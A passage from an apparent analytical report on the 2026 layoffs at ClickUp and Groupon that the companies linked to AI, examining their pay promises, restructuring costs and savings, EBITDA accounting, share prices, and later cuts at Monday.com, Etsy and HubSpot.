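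| $200,000 | $57.2 million | $28.6 million | $28,200 | 38 people |
| $250,000 | $71.5 million | $35.8 million | $35,300 | 47 people |

ClickUp could afford million-dollar salaries under any of these assumptions, but only for 2% to 5% of its staff, and the rest would get nothing from this half of the savings. The average cost could be at the lower end if many of those dismissed worked in support or outside the United States. Severance would also use up part of the money in the first year.

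The promise to return most of the savings is hard to reconcile with the new bands, because ClickUp pays the high salaries only for exceptional results. Jan Hendrik von Ahlen, co-founder of the recruiting site JobLeads, told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that $1 million was more of a ceiling than a typical salary, and that a handful of employees, if any, would reach it. If five did, their raises would cost $3.75 million, or about 9% of the $43 million. To keep the promise, ClickUp would have to return at least another $18 million or so through ordinary raises and bonuses, but Evans's announcement focused on the exceptional raises.

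ClickUp's earlier rewards were more modest. Evans told Lazzaro that employees get more pay directly for making a workflow ten times as productive. When Lazzaro asked how often this had happened, a ClickUp representative said the company had given about five performance awards a month, including shares, since 2022, and had changed the criteria in the past year to favour employees who got unusually good business results with AI. The representative did not say how many awards were for a tenfold gain.

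### Whether the layoff was about cost

Evans's denial is easy to misread because it can support three claims: that ClickUp was not in financial trouble, that its total spending on pay would not fall much, and that AI could do the work of the people it dismissed. Each could be true without the others. A profitable company can cut jobs to become more profitable. A company can dismiss 286 people, spend all the savings on raises and still find that its AI agents can't do the work.

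ClickUp was plausibly not in trouble. Its recurring revenue had passed $300 million, and in February 2026 it announced six senior appointments meant to help it reach $1 billion. But Agarwal said in the same announcement that "most companies plateau around this stage" and that ClickUp was choosing "re-acceleration", which normally implies that growth has slowed. ClickUp did not publish its growth rate or profits, so outsiders can't tell how strong its position was.

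The claim about total pay depends on a promise about the future. Even if Evans kept it, ClickUp could keep up to half of the savings, because he promised only "most" of them. At $150,000 a job, half would be about $21 million a year, or 7% of $300 million in revenue. Evans may not have been aiming for this money, but a company preparing to sell shares to the public would want it.

ClickUp also had a new cost to cover, because it pays for computing each time a customer uses an AI feature. Agarwal told Asplund that AI was reducing software companies' gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, so they could no longer count on 80%. On revenue of $300 million, a drop of five percentage points in gross margin would cost ClickUp $15 million a year. AI can therefore give a software company a reason to cut its payroll even where it doesn't replace any employees.

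The layoff also raised ClickUp's recurring revenue per employee, a figure investors use to compare software companies. On $300 million in recurring revenue, the figure rose 28%, from about $231,000 to about $296,000, although nobody at ClickUp had become more productive. As an example of how much investors liked small workforces that spring, Carey cited Polsia, a one-year-old startup run by its founder with no employees, which had raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million.

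There is less evidence that AI could do the work of those who left. ClickUp's examples show agents coordinating seminars, preparing analyses and summarizing messages under the supervision of employees. The most direct test would have been to run a department with fewer people before cutting staff, but ClickUp did not report doing this. Other companies have found it difficult to move from assisting employees with AI to replacing them. Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its agents fell short, as Stan reported in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026).

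Monday.com, one of ClickUp's main competitors, used similar words when it cut about 20% of its staff in July, but its co-chief executive, Eran Zinman, denied that the company was replacing people with AI (Kovar, 2026, *‘Painful Decision’*). Evans made no such denial, so his account of the layoff depends more on what ClickUp's agents can do.

### Objections and ClickUp's answers

Von Ahlen told SHRM that the employees who stay after a layoff usually become less productive, because they trust the company less, have more work and fear that they will be next. One person who takes over the work of three may burn out, even with AI, which often takes time to set up. He also thought that large raises for a few would make the others ask why they had been left out. Ron Seifert of the consultancy Korn Ferry defended raises after a layoff, since a company has good reason to keep people with rare skills.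 His argument works best for raises that go to many people, and he thought that even modest ones could help.

HRKatha reported that other critics online expected heavy reliance on AI to weaken ClickUp's user research and its understanding of what customers want. Evans's plan addresses this by having front-liners spend almost all their time with customers. But a salesperson in a meeting is usually trying to close a deal or keep an account, while a researcher can watch someone fail to find a button and report it without worrying about a sale. An AI agent can sort through hundreds of recorded conversations, but what it finds depends on whether somebody asked useful questions in them.

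Carey objected that employees who manage agents now may be redundant later. Evans's assurance that people who automate their jobs will always have a job is hard to accept as a general rule. If better agents allowed someone like Cabasso to oversee 74 agents instead of 37, ClickUp would need half as many people to oversee the same number of agents. It would keep everyone only if it found enough new work for agents to do. Evans has a practical reason to give the assurance, since employees who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to automate them. In the *Fortune* profile, which appeared three days before he dismissed more than a fifth of his staff, he said that rewards mattered because staff might otherwise fear that AI would replace them.

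Another objection is that ClickUp has not shown that its methods work. Jungco (2026) wrote in *ClickUp Cuts 22% of Staff as CEO Pushes AI-First ‘100x Org’ Model* that a smaller workforce lowers costs quickly but doesn't prove that AI has improved the quality of the work. Jungco cited a Gartner survey in which about 80% of companies using autonomous technology had cut jobs, though the cuts had not always brought meaningful financial returns. ClickUp responds that it measures the value its agents create and the time they save, not how much AI its staff use. These measures are better than usage, but both require estimating what would have happened without the agent. For example, if an agent writes a report that would have taken an employee three hours, it saves that time only if somebody needed the report.

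ClickUp has a commercial interest in these measurements as well as in agents. Carey reported that Evans was apparently preparing to turn the measurements into a product for customers. In June, ClickUp (2026) launched Brain2, a new version of its AI product, which it advertised as an AI that knows a customer's company and does the work.

Agarwal expected ClickUp to eventually earn most of its revenue by charging for the use of agents, because people would do "a hundred times more work" than today and agents would do the additional part. Customers who believe a hundredfold gain is possible will buy more of what ClickUp hopes to sell. A company that makes agents should use them itself, and Evans probably believes in the idea, since he would lose a lot if the layoff damaged ClickUp's product. But a customer deciding whether to buy the agents, or to dismiss staff because of them, would need ClickUp's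 results from before and after the cut, and Evans published his conclusions without them.

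## Groupon discloses up to 400 job cuts, 26 May 2026

Groupon's board approved a restructuring plan on 21 May 2026, the same day ClickUp dismissed 22% of its staff. Groupon disclosed the plan in a Form 8-K on 26 May. The plan would cut up to 400 employee and contractor positions worldwide in what the company called the "initial phase" of the restructuring. Groupon also published estimates of the plan's costs and savings.

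### The terms of the plan

The American Bazaar (2026) wrongly dated the filing to 21 May, and PYMNTS's *Groupon Cuts 400 Jobs to Fund AI Pivot* (2026) wrongly called 26 May a Monday. Groupon filed on Tuesday, 26 May. Monday was Memorial Day, a US public holiday, so Tuesday was the second business day after the board's decision. Bloomberg Law reported the news at 8:23 a.m. New York time, about an hour before the stock market opened.

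Groupon expected to make most of the cuts by the end of September and the rest later, in countries where the law requires it to consult staff, according to the Miami Herald's *Discount giant Groupon cuts 100s of jobs after customer shift* (2026). Groupon had told shareholders on 7 May that the outcome of such talks was "not predetermined", so the final number could be lower than 400. PYMNTS left out both qualifications and wrote that the cuts "will occur" by the end of the third quarter.

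The number could also rise, because the limit of 400 applied only to the first phase. Groupon was considering further cost cuts and automation under Project Foundry. These would need the board's approval, and Groupon expected to finish them by the end of 2027.

Groupon announced in the same filing that its chief operating officer, Jiri Ponrt, would leave on 10 July, as the company began to rebuild its operations. He gave notice on the day the board approved the plan. Ponrt and chief executive Dusan Senkypl are partners in Pale Fire Capital, the Prague investment firm that is Groupon's largest investor. Groupon said his resignation was voluntary and did not result from any disagreement. His job was not one of the 400, and Groupon hired a successor in August.

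### Which jobs would go

Mike Tepeli, a Groupon spokesperson, told the Chicago Tribune on 27 May that the company would cut staff in sales, software engineering, customer service and human resources. The Miami Herald's *Groupon laying off 400 employees*, a reprint of the Tribune's report, also quotes him saying Groupon was "not fully replacing" its sales team. AI would help find businesses that might want to sell on Groupon and send them follow-up emails.

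IBTimes UK's *Groupon Cuts 25% Workforce Globally* (2026) went further, crediting savings of up to $25 million in its headline to voice agents replacing salespeople. That figure covers the whole plan, including engineers and human resources staff, and the voice agents were still being piloted in May.

Tepeli said the Chicago headquarters would lose some jobs but would not say how many each country would lose. The Chicago office had grown from 150 people in January 2024 to 377 at the end of 2025, while Groupon's total workforce fell by 479. The rest of the company therefore shrank by about 700 employees in those two years, roughly a third of its staff.

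Tepeli also said that the AI programme would make Groupon's operations ten times as efficient. The layoff implies a much smaller gain. If Groupon cut 400 of its 1,645 employees and the rest did all the work, each would do about 1.3 times as much as before. With a tenfold gain, 165 people could run the company, or the remaining 1,245 could do more than seven times its current work, but Groupon was forecasting revenue growth of only 3% to 5%. Tepeli's figure may be true of a single task, such as writing follow-up emails, but it can't be true of the whole company.

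He gave two reasons for acting quickly. The first was that Groupon had adopted mobile and cloud technology late and had lost time, talent and market position each time it waited. This is a good reason to start using AI agents early, but a weaker one for dismissing people before it is clear that the agents work, because a company can adopt a technology early and cut staff later.

The second reason was cost. Groupon said in a statement that the "margin economics" of expanding in local commerce do not support a "human-bandwidth solution", meaning that it earns too little from each merchant to pay more people to recruit and serve them. Groupon keeps about 30% of billings, so a spa that sells $10,000 of vouchers a year brings in about $3,000. A salesperson who costs $60,000 a year would need 20 such spas to cover that cost alone. The argument is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Senkypl's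 assurance that saving money was not the main motive.

The Miami Herald suggested a cause that doesn't depend on what AI agents can do, which is that people now find restaurants and spas through TikTok, Instagram and Google. Groupon has 16.2 million active customers, down from 29.6 million at the end of 2020. Customers made 25 million purchases in the last quarter of 2020 and 10 million in the last quarter of 2025. Over those five years of layoffs, Groupon's workforce fell from 4,159 to 1,734, so quarterly purchases per employee fell slightly, from about 6,000 to about 5,800. This comparison is rough because Groupon used to sell more physical goods, which probably take less work per sale than local deals. But a company with these numbers might well have cut jobs again without AI.

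### What share of the workforce Groupon was cutting

News reports put the cut at 23% to 25% of Groupon's workforce. The American Bazaar divided 400 by the 1,734 employees Groupon had at the end of 2025 and got 23%. Tech Jack Solutions' *Groupon Cuts 400 Jobs Citing AI, Stock Rises 10%* (2026) used a rounded workforce of 1,700 and got 23.5%. Using the more recent count of 1,645, from the end of March, gives 24%.

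All these percentages are flawed because the 400 positions include contractors but the employee counts do not, as The American Bazaar noted. Nobody outside Groupon knows how many of the 400 were contractors. The table shows how much this could change the percentages if Groupon cut all 400 positions.

| Contractors among the 400 | Employees among the 400 | Share of 1,645 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 24% |
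| 50 | 350 | 21% |
| 100 | 300 | 18% |
| 150 | 250 | 15% |
| 200 | 200 | 12% |

The cut as a share of all positions, including contractors, also depends on how many contractors Groupon used. If it had 355, for example, its total workforce was 2,000 and the cut was 20%.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison with the cut of about 15% that Groupon was considering in early May. The headcount table in its May shareholder letter lists 1,734 for the end of 2025, which matches the count that excludes contractors. If the 15% also excluded contractors, it meant about 247 employees, and the plan to cut 400 positions looks about 60% larger. Groupon may have decided on a deeper cut in the two weeks before the board met. But if about 150 of the 400 were contractors, the two figures describe the same plan.

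### The savings and the new forecast

Groupon's *IR 2Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published in August, repeats the estimates from the May filing. The table lists them, assuming that Groupon reinvests half of the 2026 savings, the most it planned to reinvest.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-off charges, mostly severance | $7 million | $13 million |
| Annualized savings | $20 million | $25 million |
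| Gross savings in 2026 | $10 million | $12 million |
| Half of the 2026 savings, reinvested | $5 million | $6 million |
| Net savings in 2026 | $5 million | $6 million |

Groupon put the net figure at about $5 million. The 2026 savings are about half the annualized savings, so the positions would have to end around the start of July on average. Since Groupon expected to finish most of the cuts by the end of September, it must have planned to make many of them in the first few weeks.

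The annualized savings come to between $50,000 and $62,500 for each of the 400 positions, less than in Groupon's earlier layoffs. In 2020 it expected to save at least $100,000 a year for each of the first 1,400 positions it cut, and in 2023 about $140,000 for each of 500. Groupon may have been cutting mainly junior staff, contractors or people in countries with lower wages. It probably wasn't dismissing many experienced American software engineers, although AI agents had advanced furthest in engineering.

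The low cost per job also explains why such a large layoff would save so little. Groupon's overhead, excluding stock compensation and depreciation, ran at about $236 million a year in the first quarter. Cutting up to a quarter of the workforce would reduce it by only 8% to 11%.

The plan would nevertheless pay for itself quickly. In the best case, with $7 million in charges and $25 million in yearly savings, Groupon would recover its costs in a little over three months. In the worst case, with $13 million in charges and $20 million in yearly savings, it would need nearly eight. After that, as long as sales held up, the layoff would add to profit whether or not AI agents did the work of the people who left. Groupon keeps about 90 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its service, so it would have to lose $22 million to $28 million of yearly revenue, about 5%, to cancel out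 the savings.

Groupon planned to spend the reinvested money on marketing, AI infrastructure and "talent density", a management term for the proportion of very capable staff. The Tribune reported that AI infrastructure would get up to half of the year's savings, but that half also had to cover marketing and talent density. Even if Groupon had put all of it into AI, it would have spent at most $6 million, about a sixth of its marketing spending in the first quarter alone. It is hard to argue from these figures that Groupon was cutting jobs because it needed the money for AI.

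The limit on reinvestment applied only to 2026. The Tribune also reported projected net savings of $7.5 million for 2027, which looks too low. Even if Groupon reinvested half of a full year's savings, it would keep $10 million to $12.5 million. The figure would make sense if Groupon meant $7.5 million on top of the $5 million for 2026, which would bring the total to $12.5 million, the top of that range.

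Along with the plan, Groupon raised its 2026 forecast for adjusted EBITDA from $70–75 million to $75–80 million. The $5 million increase equals the net savings Groupon expected in 2026, so the layoff accounts for all of it. Groupon's revenue forecast in August was still the one it had published on 7 May.

The match also bears on Senkypl's claim about his motive. Groupon planned to keep at least half of the savings, and it told investors so the same day and included them in its profit forecast. If it had cut jobs only to move faster, it could have spent all the savings on that and left the forecast unchanged. Speed may still have been its main purpose.

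### Why the board's approval changed the accounts

The new forecast counts the savings from the layoff but not its cost, because adjusted EBITDA excludes special charges such as severance under a board-approved plan. Sharecast News' *Groupon to lay off 400 staff worldwide, shares rise* (2026) wrongly described the forecast as taking the charges into account. If Groupon had included the charges of $7 million to $13 million, the plan would have lowered its 2026 forecast by $2 million to $8 million. The actual effect on 2026 might be somewhat smaller, because long consultations could push part of the severance into 2027.

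By contrast, the roughly $2 million of severance in the first quarter had lowered adjusted EBITDA. On the 8 May call, Sean McGowan, an analyst at ROTH Capital Partners, asked why Groupon had not excluded this cost. Rana Kashyap, the chief financial officer, said the dismissals were part of the company's ongoing activities and not part of a board-approved restructuring (Intrinsic Alpha, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). McGowan replied that most investors would exclude the severance and conclude that Groupon had not missed its forecast.

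Kashyap's policy was stricter than necessary in the first quarter and made Groupon look worse, but from the second quarter it worked in the company's favour. The next table shows adjusted EBITDA for both quarters, first as Groupon reported it and then with severance treated the same way in each.

| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severance and related charges | About $2 million | $3.2 million |
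| Part of a board-approved plan | No | Yes |
| Adjusted EBITDA as reported | $12.8 million | $14.8 million |
| Including these charges in both quarters | $12.8 million | $11.7 million |
| Excluding these charges in both quarters | $14.8 million | $14.8 million |

The apparent $2 million improvement in adjusted EBITDA between the two quarters comes entirely from the change in how Groupon treated the charges. Groupon had forecast $13 million to $15 million for the second quarter. It finished near the top of that range, but would have fallen below it if the charges had counted.

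Severance is close to a regular expense at Groupon, and an investor who ignores it every time will overestimate what the company earns. Groupon defines special charges as including items that are "unusual in nature or infrequently occurring". Leaving such items out is reasonable, because a one-time payment can obscure what a company earns in a normal year. But Groupon lists three earlier restructuring plans among its special charges, one from 2020, one from 2022 and one for Italy, so the 2026 plan is the fourth in seven years. If the board approves a further phase for 2027, Groupon can leave those charges out as well.

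### The share price

Groupon's shares rose after the disclosure, but sources differ on how much. Sharecast News reported them up 3.4% at $19.57 late on Tuesday morning in New York, which implies a previous close of about $18.93. IBTimes UK reported a rise of more than 5% for the day, to at least $19.87, the highest price since November. Tech Jack Solutions reported a gain of about 10%, to about $20.80.

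These figures are compatible if they cover different periods. Stocktwits' *GRPN Stock Rises Premarket* (2026) reports that the shares rose again on Wednesday before the market opened. A 5% gain on Tuesday and another 5% on Wednesday would total about 10%. This is the most likely explanation, although a brief peak on Tuesday could also have produced the higher figure.

Tech Jack Solutions saw the rise in Groupon's share price as another case of investors rewarding job cuts that a company attributes to AI. The rise is poor evidence for this view because Groupon raised its profit forecast in the same announcement. The midpoint went from $72.5 million to $77.5 million, an increase of 7%. An investor who valued Groupon at a fixed multiple of its adjusted EBITDA would have paid about 7% more for the company, whatever they thought about AI. That is between the 5% and 10% rises given in news reports.

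Investors had to believe that Groupon could lose up to 400 people without losing many sales. Some may have believed this because they trusted the AI agents, and others because they thought Groupon employed too many people. Investors had also known since 7 May that a cut of about 15% was likely, so only part of the news was new. The chief operating officer's resignation may have worried some of them.

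The one-day rise of 5% also seems small for this share. Groupon had paid an average of $11.80 for the shares it bought back in April and early May, so the price had already climbed about 60% before the announcement. Twelve Data's *Historical data* (2026) shows the shares gaining 11% in London from the opening on 21 May to the close on 22 May, before Groupon published the plan. Few of its shares change hands in London, so those prices are less reliable.

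The gain didn't last. The shares closed at $18.80 on 2 June, according to Stock Unlock's *GRPN* (2026), slightly below their price before the announcement.

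## What happened at both companies, June to December 2026

On 6 August 2026, Groupon published its first results since announcing the layoffs. Revenue and billings had both fallen 1% from a year earlier, and Groupon told shareholders that its restructuring was "on track". The results run only to the end of June, less than six weeks after the board approved the plan. Groupon was due to report its third quarter on 9 November. The company figures below stop at 30 June and the share prices at 4 November, so they don't show whether Groupon met its autumn forecast. ClickUp published no results.

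### Groupon's second quarter

IT Business Net reported that customers bought 8.5 million vouchers and other items in the quarter, 7% fewer than a year before. Billings held up because the average price of an item rose from $46 to about $49. Groupon was deliberately selling fewer goods, but that explains less than a third of the drop. Sales of local deals also fell by 5%. The number of active customers rose 2%, so the typical customer was buying less often.

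Fewer purchases also mean less work. Customer service workload, for example, depends more on the number of vouchers sold than on their price. A company that handles 7% fewer purchases can manage with somewhat fewer staff even if its software doesn't improve.

Most of the weakness was in North American local services, which bring in about three quarters of Groupon's revenue. The table shows their growth over five quarters, along with Groupon's worldwide sales headcount and its overhead, excluding depreciation and stock-based pay.

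| Quarter | North America local billings, yearly change | North America local units, yearly change | Sales staff | Overhead ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | +20% | +13% | 556 | 59.6 |
| Q3 2025 | +18% | +11% | 560 | 55.0 |
| Q4 2025 | +9% | +3% | 634 | 52.5 |
| Q1 2026 | +2% | −4% | 643 | 59.0 |
| Q2 2026 | −1% | −6% | 553 | 57.2 |

Groupon's adjusted EBITDA, which excludes $3.2 million of restructuring charges, fell to $14.8 million in the second quarter of 2026 from $15.6 million a year earlier. Groupon spent $2.4 million less on overhead, but it spent $1.9 million more on marketing and earned $1.0 million less in gross profit. Most of the saving probably came from earlier cuts, since Groupon had already lost 18% of its employees in the year to March.

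### The work AI was doing by August

In May, Groupon could show few results from Project Foundry. By August, it was reporting that AI was building and adjusting tens of thousands of local advertising campaigns, and that output per developer had more than doubled in six months. It also said that AI was resolving "the large majority" of customer support contacts on its own, about three times as fast as at the start of the year.

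The claim about support is the best evidence so far that AI was doing work that Groupon's staff used to do, and customer service was one of the departments where the company had said it would cut jobs. But the share of contacts AI handles can overstate the share of work it does. Suppose customers send 1,000 requests. 700 are simple and take a person four minutes each, and 300 are hard and take twenty. An AI system that resolves all the simple ones handles 70% of the requests but saves only about a third of the working time. Groupon also didn't say what share AI had handled a year earlier, or how often customers came back with a problem that the company had counted as resolved.

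Groupon did not explain how it measures developers' output. If it counts changes to the code, Evans's objection to counting pull requests applies too. Average output per developer also rises when a company dismisses its slower developers. If a company cuts its developers from 100 to 80 and each then produces twice as much, total output rises by 60%. That would be a good result, but Senkypl had spoken in March of increasing the output of new features at least tenfold.

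Another example supports his claim that the purpose was speed. According to the letter, one team could now notice something in customers' behaviour in the morning and release a feature in response the same day, which used to take months. Both this and the gain in developers' output came before Groupon had finished most of the cuts. The company may have needed these gains before it could safely dismiss people, or it may have been able to get faster without the cuts.

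Groupon's idea of its future staff had also become very similar to ClickUp's. It wanted AI to do all the repetitive work, so that employees would either manage agents or talk to customers and merchants. These roles roughly match Evans's system managers and front-liners. In Groupon's *GRPN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management had described Foundry as removing "the analytical and engineering layers" between an idea and its execution, which implies that Groupon intended to have fewer analysts and engineers.

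### Merchants and the voice agents

Groupon's number of small and medium-sized merchants in North America was roughly flat in the first quarter and slightly lower in the second than a year before. Groupon blamed weak recruitment of new merchants and said its North American supply was "running behind our expectations". It kept its target of roughly doubling new merchants' share of that supply.

Groupon's August letter doesn't mention the AI voice agents, which were supposed to set up most meetings with new merchants by the end of 2026. Quartr's *Groupon (GRPN) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), which draws on a transcript of the August call, doesn't mention them either.

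The omission doesn't mean that the voice agents had failed, since summaries leave things out and a company may have several reasons not to discuss a pilot. But Groupon did describe what AI had done in advertising, engineering and customer support. If voice agents had already been bringing in many merchants, it would have had good reason to tell shareholders, who were reading that recruiting merchants was the company's main weakness.

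Groupon also set vaguer goals for the end of the year, when it expected the company to be "AI-fluent by default" and all its staff to be working "AI-native by default". Fluency in AI has no measure comparable to the share of meetings set up by the voice agents, which an outsider could check if Groupon published it.

The letter put more weight on new managers as the remedy for the shortage of merchants. Adi Rajkumar became chief operating officer in the first week of August, and Mark Marge joined as a vice-president for marketplace strategy and operations. Both had worked at other local marketplaces, and Groupon expected them to use that experience to improve its supply of merchants city by city, though they may also use voice agents.

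Groupon's sales staff shrank by 14% in the second quarter of 2026, from 643 to 553. It had also shrunk in the second quarter of 2025, from 694 to 556, though some of those people may have left with a business that Groupon sold that quarter. Groupon then hired again and had a sales staff of 634 by that December. The 2026 drop may therefore not be the planned replacement of salespeople by software that it looks like.

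In June 2026, Groupon had almost exactly as many sales staff as in June 2025, before it started Foundry. To show that agents had replaced salespeople, it would have to keep its sales staff near 550 and recruit more merchants than it did with the same number in 2025. If it hires again, as it did in late 2025, the agents probably did not replace salespeople.

### Positions cut and money saved

Groupon's letter did not say how many of the 400 positions it had cut by the end of June, but its charges allow a rough estimate. By then it had booked $3.2 million of the $7 million to $13 million it expected, or about 25% to 46%. If every position cost the same to cut, that would be about 100 to 180 positions. The number could be higher if Groupon began in countries where severance is cheap, or lower if it booked some severance before people left.

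Groupon reported no savings to date, and its accounts to June don't show any. Overhead was $57.2 million in the second quarter, about the same as in the first quarter excluding $2 million of severance. This is unsurprising so soon after the decision, but nearly all of the $10 million to $12 million in savings expected for 2026 therefore had to come in the second half, at $5 million to $6 million a quarter.

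Those savings will be hard to see from outside, because overhead changes by more than the expected savings even without a formal restructuring. It fell by $7 million between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, then rose by $6.5 million in the next quarter. Comparing each quarter with the same one a year before is better, but would still understate the savings if Groupon spent some of the money on AI infrastructure or higher salaries, which are also overhead.

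Quartr's *Groupon (GRPN) Investor update summary* describes half of Groupon's payroll savings as reinvested in marketing, AI and talent. In May, half had been the upper limit. Management was also aiming for bookings growth of more than 20%, far from the current 1% decline in billings, though it gave no formal long-term forecast.

Groupon announced no further phase of cuts in its August letter. Quartr reported that management would keep reviewing possible cost cuts and automation through 2027, as it had said in May.

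### The forecast for the rest of the year

Groupon forecast third-quarter billings growth of 4% to 6%, revenue of $128 million to $130 million, and adjusted EBITDA of $19 million to $21 million. (Quartr's summary misprints the revenue forecast as $228 million to $230 million.) Groupon planned to publish the results after the market closed on 9 November and hold a call with analysts the next morning (IT Business Net, *Groupon Announces Date for Third Quarter 2026 Financial Results*, 2026).

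To meet the forecast, Groupon needed billings of about $433 million to $441 million and adjusted EBITDA 8% to 20% above the $17.5 million of a year earlier. This was plausible in August, because growth had already reached the mid-single digits in July and Groupon only had to keep up that pace for two more months.

The fourth quarter looked much harder. Groupon had missed its second-quarter sales forecast but kept its full-year forecast unchanged, so it had more to make up. The table shows what Groupon would need in the fourth quarter if the third quarter and the full year both came in at the low end of its forecasts, or both at the high end.

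| | Q4 2025, actual | Q4 2026, low end | Q4 2026, high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $132.7 million | $143 million (+8%) | $151 million (+14%) |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $20.9 million | $28 million (+36%) | $31 million (+50%) |

Groupon acknowledged that the growth it needed "runs ahead of our current pace". It expected growth to pick up for three reasons, which it listed in order of importance: easier comparisons with the previous year, more spending on marketing, and its "strategic bets". These bets are projects to improve search traffic, personalize the site and raise the quality of deals, and they are where Groupon uses AI to win customers. If sales did recover in the autumn, by the company's ranking AI would have contributed less than the comparison with a weak fourth quarter in 2025.

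The layoff mattered more for profit. To meet its full-year forecast, Groupon had to earn $9 million to $14 million more in adjusted EBITDA in the second half than a year earlier. The layoff's $5 million in net savings would provide between a third and a bit over half of that increase, even if sales didn't grow.

Groupon also launched two products for outside AI agents. In September, it opened its marketplace to independent developers and to agents that other companies or customers might build (Groupon, 2026). On 15 October, it relaunched LivingSocial, another deals site it owns, to test selling through such agents (Groupon, 2026). Both launches are part of Senkypl's plan to serve customers who shop through AI. They may eventually bring in sales, but they are not evidence of whether agents can do the work of the people Groupon dismissed.

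### The fall in the share price

Groupon's shares rose 47% between the beginning of June and 3 August, to $27.65, according to FinancialContent's *Groupon, Inc* (2026). Three months later they had fallen 44%, to $15.50, about 18% below their price before the layoff announcement.

The price of $15.50 comes from Jones (2026), *Groupon (NASDAQ:GRPN) Shares Climb 11.8%*, an automated stock report that calls for some caution because its latest price for 4 November is above the high it lists for that day. The general price level is still believable. Jones also puts the average price over the previous fifty trading days at $18.37 and reports that Goldman Sachs set a price target of $16 on 7 October.

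Part of the fall came with the August results. Hupp (2026), in *Groupon (NASDAQ:GRPN) Shares Down 7.8%*, reports that the shares fell from a previous close of $25.03 to $23.09 on Monday 10 August. They lost about 16% in a week. Groupon reported second-quarter revenue of $124.7 million, below the $127.1 million analysts had expected, which probably explains much of the drop.

The reason the shares then fell from $23 to $15.50 is less clear, and neither Jones nor Hupp gives one. Investors may have concluded from the number of vouchers sold that Groupon would miss its forecast for the end of the year. Analysts disagreed about what the company was worth. In August the brokerage Northland Securities had set a price target of $30, nearly twice Goldman's.

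The layoff can't explain much of this movement in Groupon's share price. The shares rose by almost half between May and August, while the company's estimate of the savings stayed the same. The fall from August to November then cut Groupon's market value by about $490 million, roughly 20 to 25 times the layoff's expected annual savings. Investors were evidently changing their minds about something larger, most likely future sales.

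### ClickUp after the layoff

There appears to be no public evidence that anyone at ClickUp has received the million-dollar salary that Evans promised in May. There also appear to be no later figures for the company's revenue, total staff or product quality, and no reports of another layoff. Six months is a short time for an employee to build a system, prove that it had "100x impact" and get a raise for it, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence against the promise. But ClickUp would have good reason to publicize the first case, to attract engineers and to sell its agents.

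In November a job board listed 39 openings at ClickUp, with pay from $65,000 to $350,000. The top figure doesn't show that Evans exaggerated about the million dollars, because the listings give pay for new hires and Evans was offering the money to people who had already produced exceptional results at ClickUp. Someone hired at $200,000 could in principle reach $1 million a few years later without that salary appearing in a listing. The $350,000 figure also doesn't show that ClickUp is generous to those who stayed, because it may have paid that much for senior jobs before the layoff.

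The number of openings is just as hard to interpret. The 39 openings equal about 4% of the roughly 1,014 people who remained in May. If one employee in ten leaves in a normal year, ClickUp has to fill about 25 jobs every three months to stay the same size, so the openings could be ordinary replacement. They could also mean that ClickUp was growing, or that it was hiring again for work its agents could not do. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing which departments lost people in May.

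ClickUp launched the AI product Brain2 in June, within weeks of the layoff, so the larger workforce must have built most of it. Brain2 is therefore also weak evidence of what the smaller staff can do. Products that ClickUp starts and finishes with that staff would be better evidence, but customers will not see many of those until 2027.

If ClickUp goes public, its accounts would show whether revenue kept growing after May and how much it paid employees in shares. They would not show whether it kept its promise about salaries, because US companies must disclose the individual pay of their top executives but not that of an engineer who earns $1 million. ClickUp could show this by publishing its total spending on pay before and after the layoff and the number of people in the new salary bands.

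### The problem of comparison

Revenue growth at Groupon in the autumn of 2026 would not by itself show that the smaller, AI-assisted company was working, though Senkypl could claim that it did. If revenue grew by 5%, it might have grown by 7% if Groupon had kept its salespeople, or by 3% if it had kept them and never used AI. A better test would compare Groupon with a similar company that adopted the same tools at the same time and did not cut its staff. Such a company is hard to find because Groupon has few close competitors of its type and size. ClickUp has a closer match in Monday.com, but Monday.com cut about a fifth of its own staff in July.

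The fall in Groupon's North American local billings in the second quarter of 2026 can't fairly be blamed on the layoff. Growth had already slowed from 20% in the second quarter of 2025 to 2% in the first quarter of 2026, before the board approved the plan, and the −1% that followed is what one would expect if that slowdown continued. It would also be wrong to credit the layoff with the recovery Groupon expected, because the company thought it would come mainly from easier year-over-year comparisons.

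Some of the companies' claims can be checked without a comparison, because they are about what the companies themselves would do. The companies have the numbers to show whether Groupon had voice agents setting up most of its meetings with new merchants by the end of December, whether it kept its sales staff small or hired again, and whether ClickUp gave most of the savings back to its employees. Groupon's investors can ask for its numbers on the company's calls.

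Groupon could also compare how well sales held up in different countries, because it would cut staff months later in those that require consultation before dismissals. The result would be only suggestive, as the countries differ in other ways. It could run a proper experiment on its voice agents by randomly assigning merchants to a call from an agent or a salesperson, then counting how many in each group sign up. ClickUp could do something similar in customer support by randomly assigning requests to AI agents or people, then asking customers whether the answer had solved their problem.

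## Later AI layoffs and the evidence on their cause

Monday.com, a competitor of ClickUp, announced in July 2026 that it would cut about 20% of its staff. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, cut about 12% in August, and HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, cut about 7% in October. All three companies mentioned AI in explaining the cuts but denied that AI efficiencies or replacement had driven them.

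### What Monday.com, Etsy and HubSpot said

The table compares statements from Monday.com, reported by Kovar; Etsy, reported by Howland (2026) in *Etsy slashes workforce by 12%, laying off 220*; and HubSpot, reported by Stan (2026) in *HubSpot to cut 660 jobs as the company pivots to AI*.

| Company | Jobs cut | What the chief executive denied | What the chief executive said about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
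| Monday.com | About 620 | The cut was "not made to reduce costs or replace people with AI" | The company's organization does not fit the new AI era |
| Etsy | About 220 | Neither cost cuts nor AI drove the cut | "AI is changing how all of us work" |
| HubSpot | About 660 | The cut "is not driven by AI-related efficiencies" | HubSpot now uses AI to deliver results for customers, not just software |

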